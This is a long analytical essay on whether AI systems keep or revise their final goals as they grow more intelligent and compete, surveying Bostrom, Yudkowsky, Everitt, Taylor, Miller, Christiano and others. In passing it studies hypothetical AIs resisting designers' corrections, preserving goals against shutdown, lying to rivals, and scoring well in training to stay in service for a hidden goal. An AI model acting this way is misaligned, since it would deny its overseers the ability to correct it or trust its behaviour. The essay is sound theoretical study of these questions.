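Armstrong's version of the thesis is explicitly about a mind at a single moment. Bostrom's is less clear. He allows a possible exception for a brilliant mind that urgently wants to be stupid. He wouldn't need this exception if he meant only a single moment, because the mind has both its intelligence and its goal until it becomes stupid. So he seems to have been thinking at least partly about whether the two can last together. In his example, though, the mind loses its intelligence and keeps its goal, which is the reverse of what the critics expect.

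### Why an agent might protect its goal

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument that a mind can keep its original goal as it grows. In his example, Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, and he judges that outcome by his current values. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a friend of all sapient life for the same reason.

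Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and thinks it is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A software agent that can copy itself needn't care much what happens to any one copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.

Say a paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 3 if it comes to care about forests instead. It keeps its goal because 100 is more than 3. It doesn't need any special attachment to the goal or any rule against changing it.

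Now suppose a partner will trade only with agents that care about forests, and the trade would yield 150 paperclips. The maximiser compares 150 with 100 and changes its goal. If it isn't sure that the partner will go through with the trade, and would make only 3 paperclips otherwise, it should change when the chance p of a successful trade satisfies:

150p + 3(1 − p) > 100

This holds when p is above 97/147, or about 66%.

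The maximiser can't just promise to look after the forests, because others may doubt that it will keep its word. Miller and colleagues explain this with a game in which an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once Alice has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she is mean, and the AI is worse off than if it could bind itself. It can solve the problem by visibly rewriting its goals so that it hates breaking its word. A good reputation would also help, but less than it helps people, because an AI that can rewrite itself at will can always repair a bad reputation with another rewrite, so others have less reason to rely on it.

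This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser worries that its programmers will switch it off, so it gives their wishes the same weight as paperclips. Later it adds human flourishing to its goals. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for a hidden switch that might turn it back into what it was, because, by the Gandhi argument, it now has reason to protect its new goal.

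Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might have to change its final goals deliberately:

1. Social signalling: others can perceive its goals, and will give it better deals if it has the right ones.
2. Social preferences: others care what its goals are, and it has reason to please or annoy them.
3. Preferences about its own goals: it might want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates, for example.
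4. Storage costs: part of its goal takes up more room than it is worth.

In the least familiar case, a maximiser deletes part of its goal to save storage. Suppose the goal includes a long appendix on how to count paperclips found in other galaxies. Storing the appendix uses resources that could have made 2 paperclips. The appendix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever mattering, and if it does, it will lead to 500 extra paperclips. It is therefore worth half a paperclip on average, which is less than the 2 given up to store it, so the maximiser should delete it.

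Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news. In a footnote, Bostrom also suggests that an agent following this theory might become altruistic towards similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because its choice would be evidence that they had made the same one. But he notes that it could get the same result by always *acting* as if it were altruistic.

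In each of these cases, the agent changes its goal because its existing goals favour the change. So the cases give little support to critics who think that a maximiser would reflect on paperclips and find them pointless. The third comes closest, but that agent already wanted to want something else.

### Which agents rewrite their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the Gandhi argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and find that it works for some agents but not others. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use next.

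Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility function rewards winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing this function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose it has ten games left. It will win 6 if it keeps its goal, but only 1 if it changes, because it will no longer care which moves it makes. With these made-up numbers, three kinds of agent would score the options like this:

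| Agent | How it expects to play after a change | Goal it uses to score the future | Keep | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | As it plays now | The new one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | As it plays now | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Carelessly | The present one | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its goal by accident and start playing badly. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, any policy it switches to will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. It might rewrite itself to run faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at chess.

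*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that a similar agent won't modify its utility function, but assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, so their agent is safe even if it breaks ties at random. In the toy simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent likewise avoids building successors with materially different reward functions, and has an incentive to stop physical processes from corrupting its own.

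These results don't contradict Bostrom's exceptions, because the model of Everitt and colleagues leaves those exceptions out. It assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on whether it has modified itself, so no partner can reward it for changing. It also assumes that the agent's utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves, so the agent can't want a different goal for its own sake, and that storing a goal takes no resources. The proof therefore covers the maximiser choosing between 100 paperclips and 3, but not the one offered a trade.

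The authors also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. They see a drawback in the realistic agent, which would resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong goal. Some researchers want an AI to learn its goals from people over time, but if its utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. A designer who tries to build a goal-revising mind could therefore end up with one that keeps its goal.

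### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

The Gandhi argument assumes that an agent should care what happens to a goal after it no longer has that goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it still has, and that abandoning a goal never involves such a failure.

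One of their examples, slightly simplified, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half-painted. They conclude that she wasn't instrumentally irrational on either day.

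A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and could see that she wouldn't get one. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that it is normally irrational to throw away something you will need, but they make an exception for the goal itself, because Marian doesn't fail to paint the wall until the second day, when it is no longer her goal. The critic replies that it is irrational not to take the necessary means to a goal, no matter when the resulting failure occurs, and that keeping the goal was one of those means.

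The critic seems right about anyone who wants *the wall to be blue*. That wish is about the wall and doesn't include the condition "as long as I still care". An agent with that condition built in would want only to act on whatever goal it had at the time, and Marian's behaviour would then make sense. But that is a different kind of agent, and another commenter writes a separate formula for each. One adds up the value of future states according to the agent's present goal, while the other uses whatever goal the agent will have at each time.

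In the discussion, Southan claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning its goal. He grants that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says that the argument isn't a prediction that AIs will change their goals. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper that uses decision theory, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving them. Southan can accept this, because a bias is weaker than a requirement. And if abandoning a goal is permissible but not obligatory, keeping it is also permissible, which is all the lasting reading requires.

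### Minds that can choose their goals

Totschnig, who thinks a general artificial mind might well replace its final goal, raises a different challenge to the Gandhi argument. According to that argument, an AI can't rationally change its final goal because the change would be bad for that goal. In the abstract of *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig writes that this relies on "questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values".

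The computer scientist Louise Dennis explains Totschnig's argument in her commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). According to Dennis, Totschnig finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could be unable to rethink what a paperclip is. It would know what paperclips are for, so it might decide that a stapler does the same job, or that ten billion clips are useless with no paper to hold. It would need some guidance to interpret its goal this way, and Totschnig thinks this comes from values, which rank above goals and give them their force. If its values came to conflict with making paperclips, it could drop that goal.

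Dennis also finds it hard to imagine something so clever and so rigid, but isn't convinced that this shows it couldn't exist. An AI could know everything about what paperclips are for and still want to make bent pieces of wire.

Values also may not make an AI's goals any less fixed. Dennis imagines an AI with "serve humanity" at the top of a hierarchy and "make paperclips" lower down. When there are enough paperclips, the AI picks something else to make. She expects Totschnig to object that the AI still can't change its top goal. If so, putting values above goals helps only if the values can change too. Totschnig considers some values that could change and others that couldn't.

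A simpler reason Dennis expects AIs to change their goals is that they will make mistakes. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so no agent has one. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal could therefore still change it by accident. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as settling for a good enough action when time is short, and Dennis thinks this might lead some of them to change their goals on purpose.

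An AI that upgrades itself many times could lose its original goal even if each upgrade is unlikely to change it. If each upgrade has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 upgrades is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal over the same 1,000 upgrades, the AI would need to reduce the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per upgrade. It would have good reason to protect its goal, for instance by testing upgrades on copies of itself or upgrading less often.

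None of this removes any minds from the space of possible minds. Totschnig says that by "can" he means general possibility, so his main claim is that there could be an artificial mind that changes its own final goal:

◇∃x R(x)

That adds minds that revise their goals to the possibilities without ruling out minds that keep them, just as the existence of converts doesn't show that nobody keeps the religion they grew up with. To contradict even the lasting reading, he would have to show that a growing mind must change its goal.

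### When the concepts change

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, poses a harder challenge. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite idea, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. In her view, a mind's values shift as it becomes more intelligent, but different minds needn't end up with the same ones.

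Her most important argument is about concepts. A mind has to express its goal in terms of some picture of what exists. More intelligent minds tend to get better pictures, and their old goals may not fit. Evolution gave people desires for things like food and social acceptance long before anyone knew any physics, and it isn't obvious what those desires amount to in a world of quantum fields. (De Blanc's "ontological crises" are cases of this kind.)

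Suppose a young AI wants paperclips, and every paperclip it has come across is a piece of bent wire that holds paper. Its concept could be "wire bent into this shape" or "thing that holds sheets together". It has never needed to choose, because both descriptions have always fit the same objects. Then it learns enough physics to hold papers together with static electricity, and it can make either 1,000 wire clips or a million electrostatic ones. Under the first description, making wire clips yields 1,000 paperclips and making electrostatic ones yields none. Under the second, the wire clips still count as 1,000, but the electrostatic ones count as a million.

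The Gandhi argument doesn't help the AI here. According to the argument, the AI should judge a new goal by its old one, but the old goal doesn't determine which description is right. Whichever description the AI chooses, one could say that it has kept its goal and made it more precise, or that it has replaced a vague goal with an exact one.

A commenter on Taylor's essay suggests that there might be a general method for carrying goals over from one picture of the world to another. Taylor replies that new theories in physics don't just add detail to old ones, so the translation has to distort something. Finding the translation with the least distortion would require choosing how to measure distortion, and she thinks that choice would be more like a preference than a fact that reason could discover. This is a good reply, but it shows only that reason doesn't force the choice of measure. Different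 AIs could come with different rules for making it.

Taylor also argues that full consistency takes too much computation for unintelligent minds, and that intelligent minds come under pressure to be consistent because others can exploit circular preferences. People who think hard about ethics also tend to notice symmetries between the things they value and adjust their values to match. Intelligence could affect goals in both ways, but neither gives a mind much reason to abandon paperclips, because wanting as many paperclips as possible is already consistent.

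The problem of changing concepts counts most against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If an AI has to do extra work to keep its goal meaningful every time its understanding of the world improves, and some goals need more of this work than others, the strong form is false. Taylor suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal at around human intelligence and become less natural above it.

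Taylor is less sure about the possibility claim. She says it might fail for values that don't fit any realistic picture of the world. For example, someone who wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, will find that there isn't any. But this exception only covers goals about things that don't exist, and paperclips exist. Taylor says in the comments that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. Another commenter argues that the possibility claim still holds for any consistent goal that a mind could state in terms of a fairly accurate picture of reality. That seems right, because an AI that knows all of physics can want paperclips, described in terms of atoms if necessary.

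Changing concepts are a bigger problem for the lasting reading, mainly because they make it vague. If nobody can tell whether the AI with the electrostatic clips still has its original goal, it is unclear whether that AI counts as a mind that kept its goal. A goal defined more exactly from the start would have fewer of these unclear cases, and a simple goal like counting to higher and higher numbers might have none.

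Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which would make them almost the same thing, though she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. A commenter thinks the angle is more like 60 degrees.

### Keeping a goal on a real computer

An agent that understands its goal perfectly and wants to keep it might still not manage to become very intelligent without changing it. On Arbital, Geraschenko points out that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will *try* to keep their goals. Someone with circular preferences could protect them as firmly as Gandhi protects his values, but those preferences would still limit what she could achieve.

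The designs that provably keep their goals don't settle whether a growing mind can keep its original goal, because they ignore the limits of real computers. Everitt and colleagues study agents that always find the best policy, and say that increasing intelligence might approach perfect rationality. The tiling agents that Yudkowsky cites do allow for unfinished reasoning, but as of early 2017 they still needed impractical amounts of computing time. He expected later designs to be more efficient.

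An AI can store a goal safely by keeping three copies and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about 0.03%, and more copies would reduce it further. The harder problem is keeping the rest of the AI acting on the goal, because even perfect copies are no use if other parts stop acting on it.

Taylor thinks there is a serious danger that an AI searching through enormous numbers of programs for useful ones may find one that pursues some end of its own and takes over the rest. Researchers call such programs "optimization daemons". She says they tend to appear when people give much more computing power to a simple design with separate beliefs and values. One commenter is confident that a designer could build in a kind of immune system against them, but neither offers a proof.

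Christiano's doubts about efficiency apply here too. He suggests that a large system might not be able to run on general-purpose machinery that contains no information about its goal. If only 0.0000001% of the system's storage held that information, most of its smaller parts would have to work without it. Spreading the goal more widely would take up space, and a complicated goal would take up more than a simple one. Arbital also reports, with the caveat that it may be misquoting him, that he gives a significant probability to only some goals being able to remain stable in powerful AIs with limited resources. For instance, an AI that retrains its own parts might be able to check only whether they produce the right sensory signals.

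Experiments on AI models can show whether particular systems keep their goals, but not whether every possible design would have trouble doing so. A practical design that worked equally well with any goal, and kept that goal as it grew, would be strong evidence for both the lasting reading and the strong form. If some goals were harder to keep than others, the strong form would be false, though the lasting reading could still be true of any goal that was not too hard for a growing mind to keep.

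## Does competition favour minds that keep their goals or minds that revise them?

Even if an AI can keep its original goal as it becomes more intelligent, it might lose to rivals that don't try to keep theirs. Whether it would lose is a question about likelihood, since the possibility claim could be true even if every paperclip maximiser that people built soon lost to its rivals.

Competition is a selection pressure because it lets some kinds of system spread and removes others. The section on selection in Arbital's article contains only a note to cover "more sophisticated concerns in multipolar scenarios", meaning situations with several powerful AIs. Critics of the thesis have discussed these concerns in more detail.

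### Building a successor without restrictions

In his 2015 review, Goertzel imagines two AIs that compete by building more and more powerful successors. One can build anything it can think of, while the other will build only successors that continue its own identity. The first has more designs to choose from, so it will probably end up with the stronger successor. Goertzel thinks an AI that insists on passing on its utility function unchanged would be at a similar disadvantage.

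The best design in a set is at least as good as the best in any subset, but how much better it is depends on how the designs vary. Suppose A can choose from 1,000 designs, while B has to reject 900 of them, and the remaining 100 are no better or worse on average. If the designs' power is spread evenly from 0 to 100, A's best design will score about 99.9 on average and B's about 99.0, which hardly matters. But if power typically varies by a factor of 2, with a few designs far ahead of the rest, A's best design will typically be about 1.7 times as powerful as B's.

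B might not have to reject any designs. If the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is true, B can take the most powerful design and give it B's own goal with no extra difficulty. Goertzel's argument therefore works only if the strong form is false, at least for the kind of AI that would be competing. It may well be false, and either way B would have to spend time checking that its successor had the right goal.

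Suppose a paperclip maximiser could build a successor that shares its goal and has a 40% chance of beating all rivals, or one that doesn't care about paperclips and has a 60% chance. If many AIs face the same choice, those that don't mind what their successors want will win more often. A defender might object that the second successor's victory wouldn't be a victory for the maximiser, because it would make no paperclips, so the maximiser should build the first. This explains why a maximiser would accept worse odds, but it doesn't change which AIs win more often.

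Goertzel himself doesn't think a simple contest between powerful AIs is very likely. He suggests that superintelligences may fuse into a single network, and that abundance may change what they want.

### The cost of an old goal

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a simpler argument for the same conclusion. An AI that doesn't make useless paperclips can put all its resources into surviving, so over time it will displace the AIs that do make them. The essay compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the pencil may stay up for quite a while but won't get up again once something knocks it over.

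The obvious reply is that a clever maximiser wouldn't make paperclips while it had dangerous rivals. It could build up wealth and defences without valuing power for its own sake, just as it could do science without being curious. During the contest, it could behave exactly like a rival that wanted only power.

This reply works best if the contest will end some day. If it never does, the maximiser may have to put off making paperclips forever. It would still want them, but an observer could not tell, and there would be no more paperclips than if it had given up the goal.

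*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, accepts that a paperclip maximiser could pursue science and power as means, but argues that keeping its goal still puts it at a disadvantage. The maximiser has to keep translating "paperclip", a concept suited to human offices, into the terms of its latest physics. It has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less attached to paperclips. It also has to defend itself against rivals that pursue general ability directly. The essay argues that even if a maximiser can manage all this, it may lose a ruthless race to AIs that don't have to.

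The essay doesn't estimate the size of this disadvantage, which could be small because a maximiser that postpones making paperclips can postpone much of the translation too. In the earlier example, an AI couldn't tell whether electrostatic clips counted as paperclips. It doesn't need to settle this while it is competing to survive, because energy and factories will be useful either way. It only has to preserve enough information about its goal to settle the question later.

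Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake would also have to translate their concepts. They would have to decide whether a billion small, fast minds amount to more intelligence than one enormous mind, or whether proving theorems counts for more than winning wars. "Intelligence" seems at least as hard to define in terms of atoms as "paperclip". An AI that didn't care about the answers would avoid this work, but it probably wouldn't value intelligence in particular.

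The essay takes its main idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks the only real ends are the "Omohundro drives", which include self-preservation, efficiency and gathering resources. Most people in this debate treat these drives, named after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, only as means. The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes Land's reason in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that everything animals and people want for its own sake began as something that helped their ancestors survive, and then grew beyond that role.

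Pollack finds this plausible as history. Loyalty and love, for example, may have begun as adaptations that helped people pass on their genes. But he points out that if nature has no purposes of its own, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, and he chooses the health and happiness of human societies. That seems right, because even if every goal started as a means to survival, nobody has to give up a goal after learning where it came from.

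The history also gives Land less support than it seems to. If a means can grow into an end, it can grow into one that no longer helps anyone survive. The 2026 essay cites monasteries, abstract mathematics and concern for fictional characters as signs that intelligence widens narrow drives into grander ones. But these examples also show that minds with goals that do little for reproduction can last a long time in a competitive world.

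Land's better argument is about risk. He changes the Gandhi story so that the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. A Gandhi who refuses keeps his values but may lose to someone who accepts. This is a real problem for a goal-keeping mind, because the upgrades that help most may be the hardest to check in advance. But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, take a small dose, or pay someone to study the side effects. How well these options work depends on how far he would fall behind in the meantime.

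### When rivals can see each other's goals

A mind might also have to revise its goal because its rivals can see that goal. An AI may rewrite its goals to make its promises believable, as described earlier, and Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other kinds of bargaining. Suppose two AIs get $100 only if they agree on how to split it. An AI that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both AIs have this preference, neither gets anything.

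More honesty isn't always an advantage either. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they will only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so if it stays silent, the attackers will know that the castle is weak. If a raid means a loss of 10 and destruction a loss of 100, the honest AI loses 50 on average, while an AI that everyone knows to be a liar loses 10.

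How far these pressures change an AI's goals depends on its surroundings. With only a few powerful rivals, Miller and colleagues expect an AI to make some changes. They expect it to give up almost all of its original goal in a "hyper-competitive" environment, which meets four conditions:

1. Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AI that does slightly worse than nearby rivals dies.
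3. All the AIs have the same technology.
4. They don't cooperate to limit the competition.

Suppose not betraying friends makes up 50% of what Bill cares about and 51% of what Cindy cares about. Other things being equal, people will choose Cindy as an ally. If Bill needs allies to survive, he has to move to 52%, and then Cindy has to respond. This continues until loyalty has crowded out nearly everything else that either of them wanted. Miller and colleagues compare this process to perfect competition in economics, in which rival firms cut their prices until none makes a profit.

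The conclusion follows from the four conditions, but those conditions are strict. Real firms often make profits because they have patents, savings or loyal customers, and some spend part of the money on things their owners like. An AI with similar advantages could keep a goal that didn't help it compete. The AIs could also agree on a limit, for example that each AI's original goals must make up at least half of what it cares about. Miller and colleagues think the AIs might fail to enforce this, because one could go below the limit in a way that only a single neighbour could see.

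An agent that revises its goals to bargain better can end up working against the goals it started with. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and, to build trust, rewrite themselves to care equally about both products. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They accept because, by their new standards, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

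To avoid this, the AI could have included in its first revision a rule against any later change that would be bad for its original goal. Miller and colleagues think that because of such rules, the weight an AI gives to paperclips would probably never fall to zero. This is hard to reconcile with their second condition. If a slight disadvantage is fatal, an AI that still gives paperclips 1% of its concern should lose to one that never cared about them. So a small concern for paperclips could survive only if the competition left at least a little slack.

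### How much a small handicap matters

All these arguments suggest that keeping a goal could put an AI at a disadvantage, but we can't tell from them how large the disadvantage would be. Christiano's toy model, from the comments on Arbital, shows why the size matters. In the model, two projects race, and the more productive one takes over the world. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

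The calculation is short. Each project's productivity is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A typical stroke of luck doubles or halves productivity, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference between two such projects has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.69, or about 0.98. The handicap shifts this difference by ln 0.95, or about −0.051. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the handicapped project's chance of winning is:

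Φ(−0.051 / 0.98) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 48%

Christiano adds that the handicap matters more over time if luck averages out. Suppose there are n independent rounds, and each round's productivity multiplies what a project has already achieved. We can then add up the logarithms. The total handicap grows in proportion to n, but the spread due to luck grows only in proportion to √n, so the chance of being ahead at the end is:

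Φ(−0.052√n)

This gives about 30% after 100 rounds and 5% after 1,000. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the handicap and the amount of luck.

| Handicap | Typical luck in each round | 1 round | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Factor of 2 | 49.6% | 46% | 37% |
| 5% | Factor of 2 | 48% | 30% | 5% |
| 20% | Factor of 2 | 41% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 5% | Factor of 10 | 49.4% | 44% | 31% |
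| 5% | Factor of 1.1 | 35% | Under 0.01% | Almost 0 |

The assumption that rounds are independent matters at least as much. Some advantages last, such as a better location or an early lead in building computers. Suppose half the variance in luck is fixed at the start and the other half changes from round to round. Then a project with a 5% handicap has about a 47% chance of being ahead however many rounds there are, because the lasting half of its luck never averages out and is usually much larger than the handicap.

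The model also applies the handicap in every round. If the handicap comes from translating a goal into new concepts, an AI might face it only when its understanding of the world changes. An AI that has the 5% handicap in 10 of 1,000 rounds still has a 49% chance of being ahead at the end.

A handicap hurts a single goal-keeping AI more when it has more rivals. Against 99 equally good rivals, a 5% handicap lowers its chance of winning a single round from 1% to about 0.83%, a relative loss of about 17%. With only one rival, the relative loss is about 4%.

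Given his other views, Christiano estimated the overall loss from a handicap like this at perhaps tenths of a percent, and he thought even slight coordination between people might avoid it. He worried more that people could easily argue that an approach was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001% as effective. An AI with a handicap that large would have no realistic chance in even one round.

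In the model, either AI could be the one with the handicap. An AI that often revises its goals might abandon projects halfway, or worry its allies, who can't be sure that it will still want the same things next year. If these problems amount to a 5% handicap, the table shows the goal-revising AI's chances instead. Nobody has measured either handicap for the kind of AI in these arguments, so we can't tell from the model which would win.

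### If one side wins for good

A small handicap adds up over many rounds, so the length of the contest matters a great deal. An AI might gain a decisive lead early on and prevent anyone from challenging it again. Bostrom calls an agent with no serious rivals a "singleton". In Christiano's model, a goal-keeping AI with a 5% handicap has a 48% chance of winning the first round. If it then becomes a singleton, the contest ends before the handicap can add up.

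*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to its argument, and concedes that a stupid goal might only need to win once. It replies that a singleton still has to watch for new threats, repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for dangers it can't fully predict, all of which takes a lot of intelligence.

That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the singleton would change its final goal. It could value intelligence as a way of protecting its paperclips. If keeping that goal makes it 5% less efficient, there is no rival to take advantage. Its descendants are a more serious problem, because competition could start again among them.

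According to the essay, it is also hard to believe that an AI reflective enough to conquer the world would never notice that its goal is an accident of training. But the AI could notice this and not mind, just as most people who know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar still enjoy sweet food.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) addresses the separate question of whether a singleton could keep its goal for a very long time. The paper argues that once AI can do everything people can, it will be technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It stresses that this is not a prediction that people will do so.

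Their argument has three parts. The first is that an institution could preserve its values in detail by storing whole artificial minds that understood them, with copies in many places. Errors in computation are also manageable, because the extra hardware needed to correct them grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion would therefore only double the hardware needed for each operation.

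The second part is about motivation, since the AIs running the institution might come to want different things as they learn about the world. The institution could keep resetting most of them to an earlier, well-tested state. For difficult decisions, it could wake several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation differently to each, and compare their answers. If a line of philosophical argument kept changing the AIs' values, a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid them to think about it.

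The last part is about threats from outside. An institution that controlled most of the world's economic and military power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival. Natural disasters would rarely be large enough to destroy it, as long as it had spare copies of everything it needed. The main exception is an alien civilisation, which might already be more powerful when the two met.

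Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about storage and defence against threats. They are less sure about motivation, because they can't identify every possible cause of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Much of this would hurt an AI that was still competing for dominance. An AI that kept erasing its own experience and refused to consider new ideas would probably fall behind a rival that did neither. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution is already dominant, and they point out that its AIs then wouldn't need to be as efficient as the alternatives, because it could ban them. So *AGI and Lock-in* gives good reason to think that a winner could keep its goal, but it doesn't give good reason to expect an AI determined to do so to beat its rivals in the first place.

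The contest could also end without a single winner. The same work suggests that groups with different values might jointly design AIs to enforce a compromise. If they did this early enough, each group could keep part of what it originally wanted.

### What competition selects for

If the contest lasts a long time, it will favour AIs that are good at surviving and reproducing, which are not necessarily the ones that revise their goals.

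Suppose 1,000 AIs each have a different final goal that never changes, and one of them wants to make as many copies of itself as possible. If the other 999 die out and copies of this one replace them, the goals in the population have changed almost completely, although no mind has revised its own goal. Selection worked by removing minds, as it did when it shaped the goals of animals.

An AI whose goal makes it compete poorly can benefit from revising that goal towards a better one. Once an AI has the best goal for competing, any further revision is a risk. Suppose the number of AIs that want to spread would grow by 10% in each generation if none revised their goal, and AIs that want anything else leave no copies. If 1% revise their goal in each generation, the number that want to spread still grows by about 9% (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089). If 10% do, the number shrinks by 1% (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99).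 In the long run, competition could favour minds that keep their goals, as long as those goals help them compete.

The winners in Goertzel's argument fit this description. He says they don't care about preserving their utility function and are "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems". But that concern is a goal, and it has to pass from each generation to the next for the process to continue. If one of these systems built a very powerful successor that only wanted to write poetry, the line of successors would end there.

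Revising goals would be more useful if the best goal for competing kept changing. Miller and colleagues consider whether one goal might be best near a black hole and another in the empty space between galaxies. They suggest that a single "meta" goal might still specify what to want in each place. An AI with such a goal would seem to want different things as it travelled, but it would follow the same rule throughout.

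There might also be no single best goal, because the best one depends on what others want. Miller and colleagues give the example of aggressive and passive AIs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that pairs of AIs compete for a prize worth 10. An aggressive AI takes the whole prize from a passive one, two passive AIs share it equally, and two aggressive AIs fight and lose 10 each on average. Each kind does better than the other when it is rare, and they do equally well when a third of the AIs are aggressive, so both can survive.

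With those exceptions, Miller and colleagues expect AIs in a hyper-competitive environment to end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also predicts convergence, but on a different goal, increasing intelligence for its own sake. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful without being very intelligent, and that huge numbers of simple AIs that copied themselves quickly and stole useful tricks from each other might beat a few brilliant ones. The reply is that ants aren't competing with people to rule the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but the commenter's AIs could change much faster, and intelligence takes computing power that an AI could use to make more copies of itself.

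An outsider could predict what the survivors would want before anyone built them, so neither endpoint is open-ended in Weinbaum and Veitas's sense. The survivors' goals wouldn't be arbitrary either, because AIs that wanted paperclips would have died out along with most other kinds.

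## What AI development has produced so far

AI companies compete to build the most capable models, and researchers have begun to measure how this competition affects the models' goals. Their evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Nobody has yet observed competition between superintelligences.

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so it can change what the model pursues. A model's behaviour can also shift during use, even though its weights stay fixed, because of what it has read or done earlier in a task. And a model might replace its goals after reflection, like the lawyer who gave up money for teaching. Critics of the paperclip maximiser mostly have reflection in mind, but nearly all the experiments are about training or use.

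### What training selects for

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. This selection pressure acts on tendencies inside one model rather than on rival models.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses this idea to predict what an AI will want. It describes an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence the AI's actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab rubbish whenever it recognises some in front of it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends this vocabulary because useful concepts for describing language models probably correspond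 to how training works.

According to the behavioural selection model, a pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to select it. How much influence it gains also depends on how likely the pattern was to arise.

Suppose three models fix a bug in a program. The first has the goal of doing what its developers intended, and the second has the goal of getting a high score. The third has a strange goal, and expects a good score to keep it in service until it can achieve that goal. All three fix the bug and get the same score, so training doesn't favour any of them. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that very different predictions about AI therefore rest on the same justification. People who expect AIs to seek reward, people who expect a jumble of habits, and people who expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all say that the kind of AI they predict would score well.

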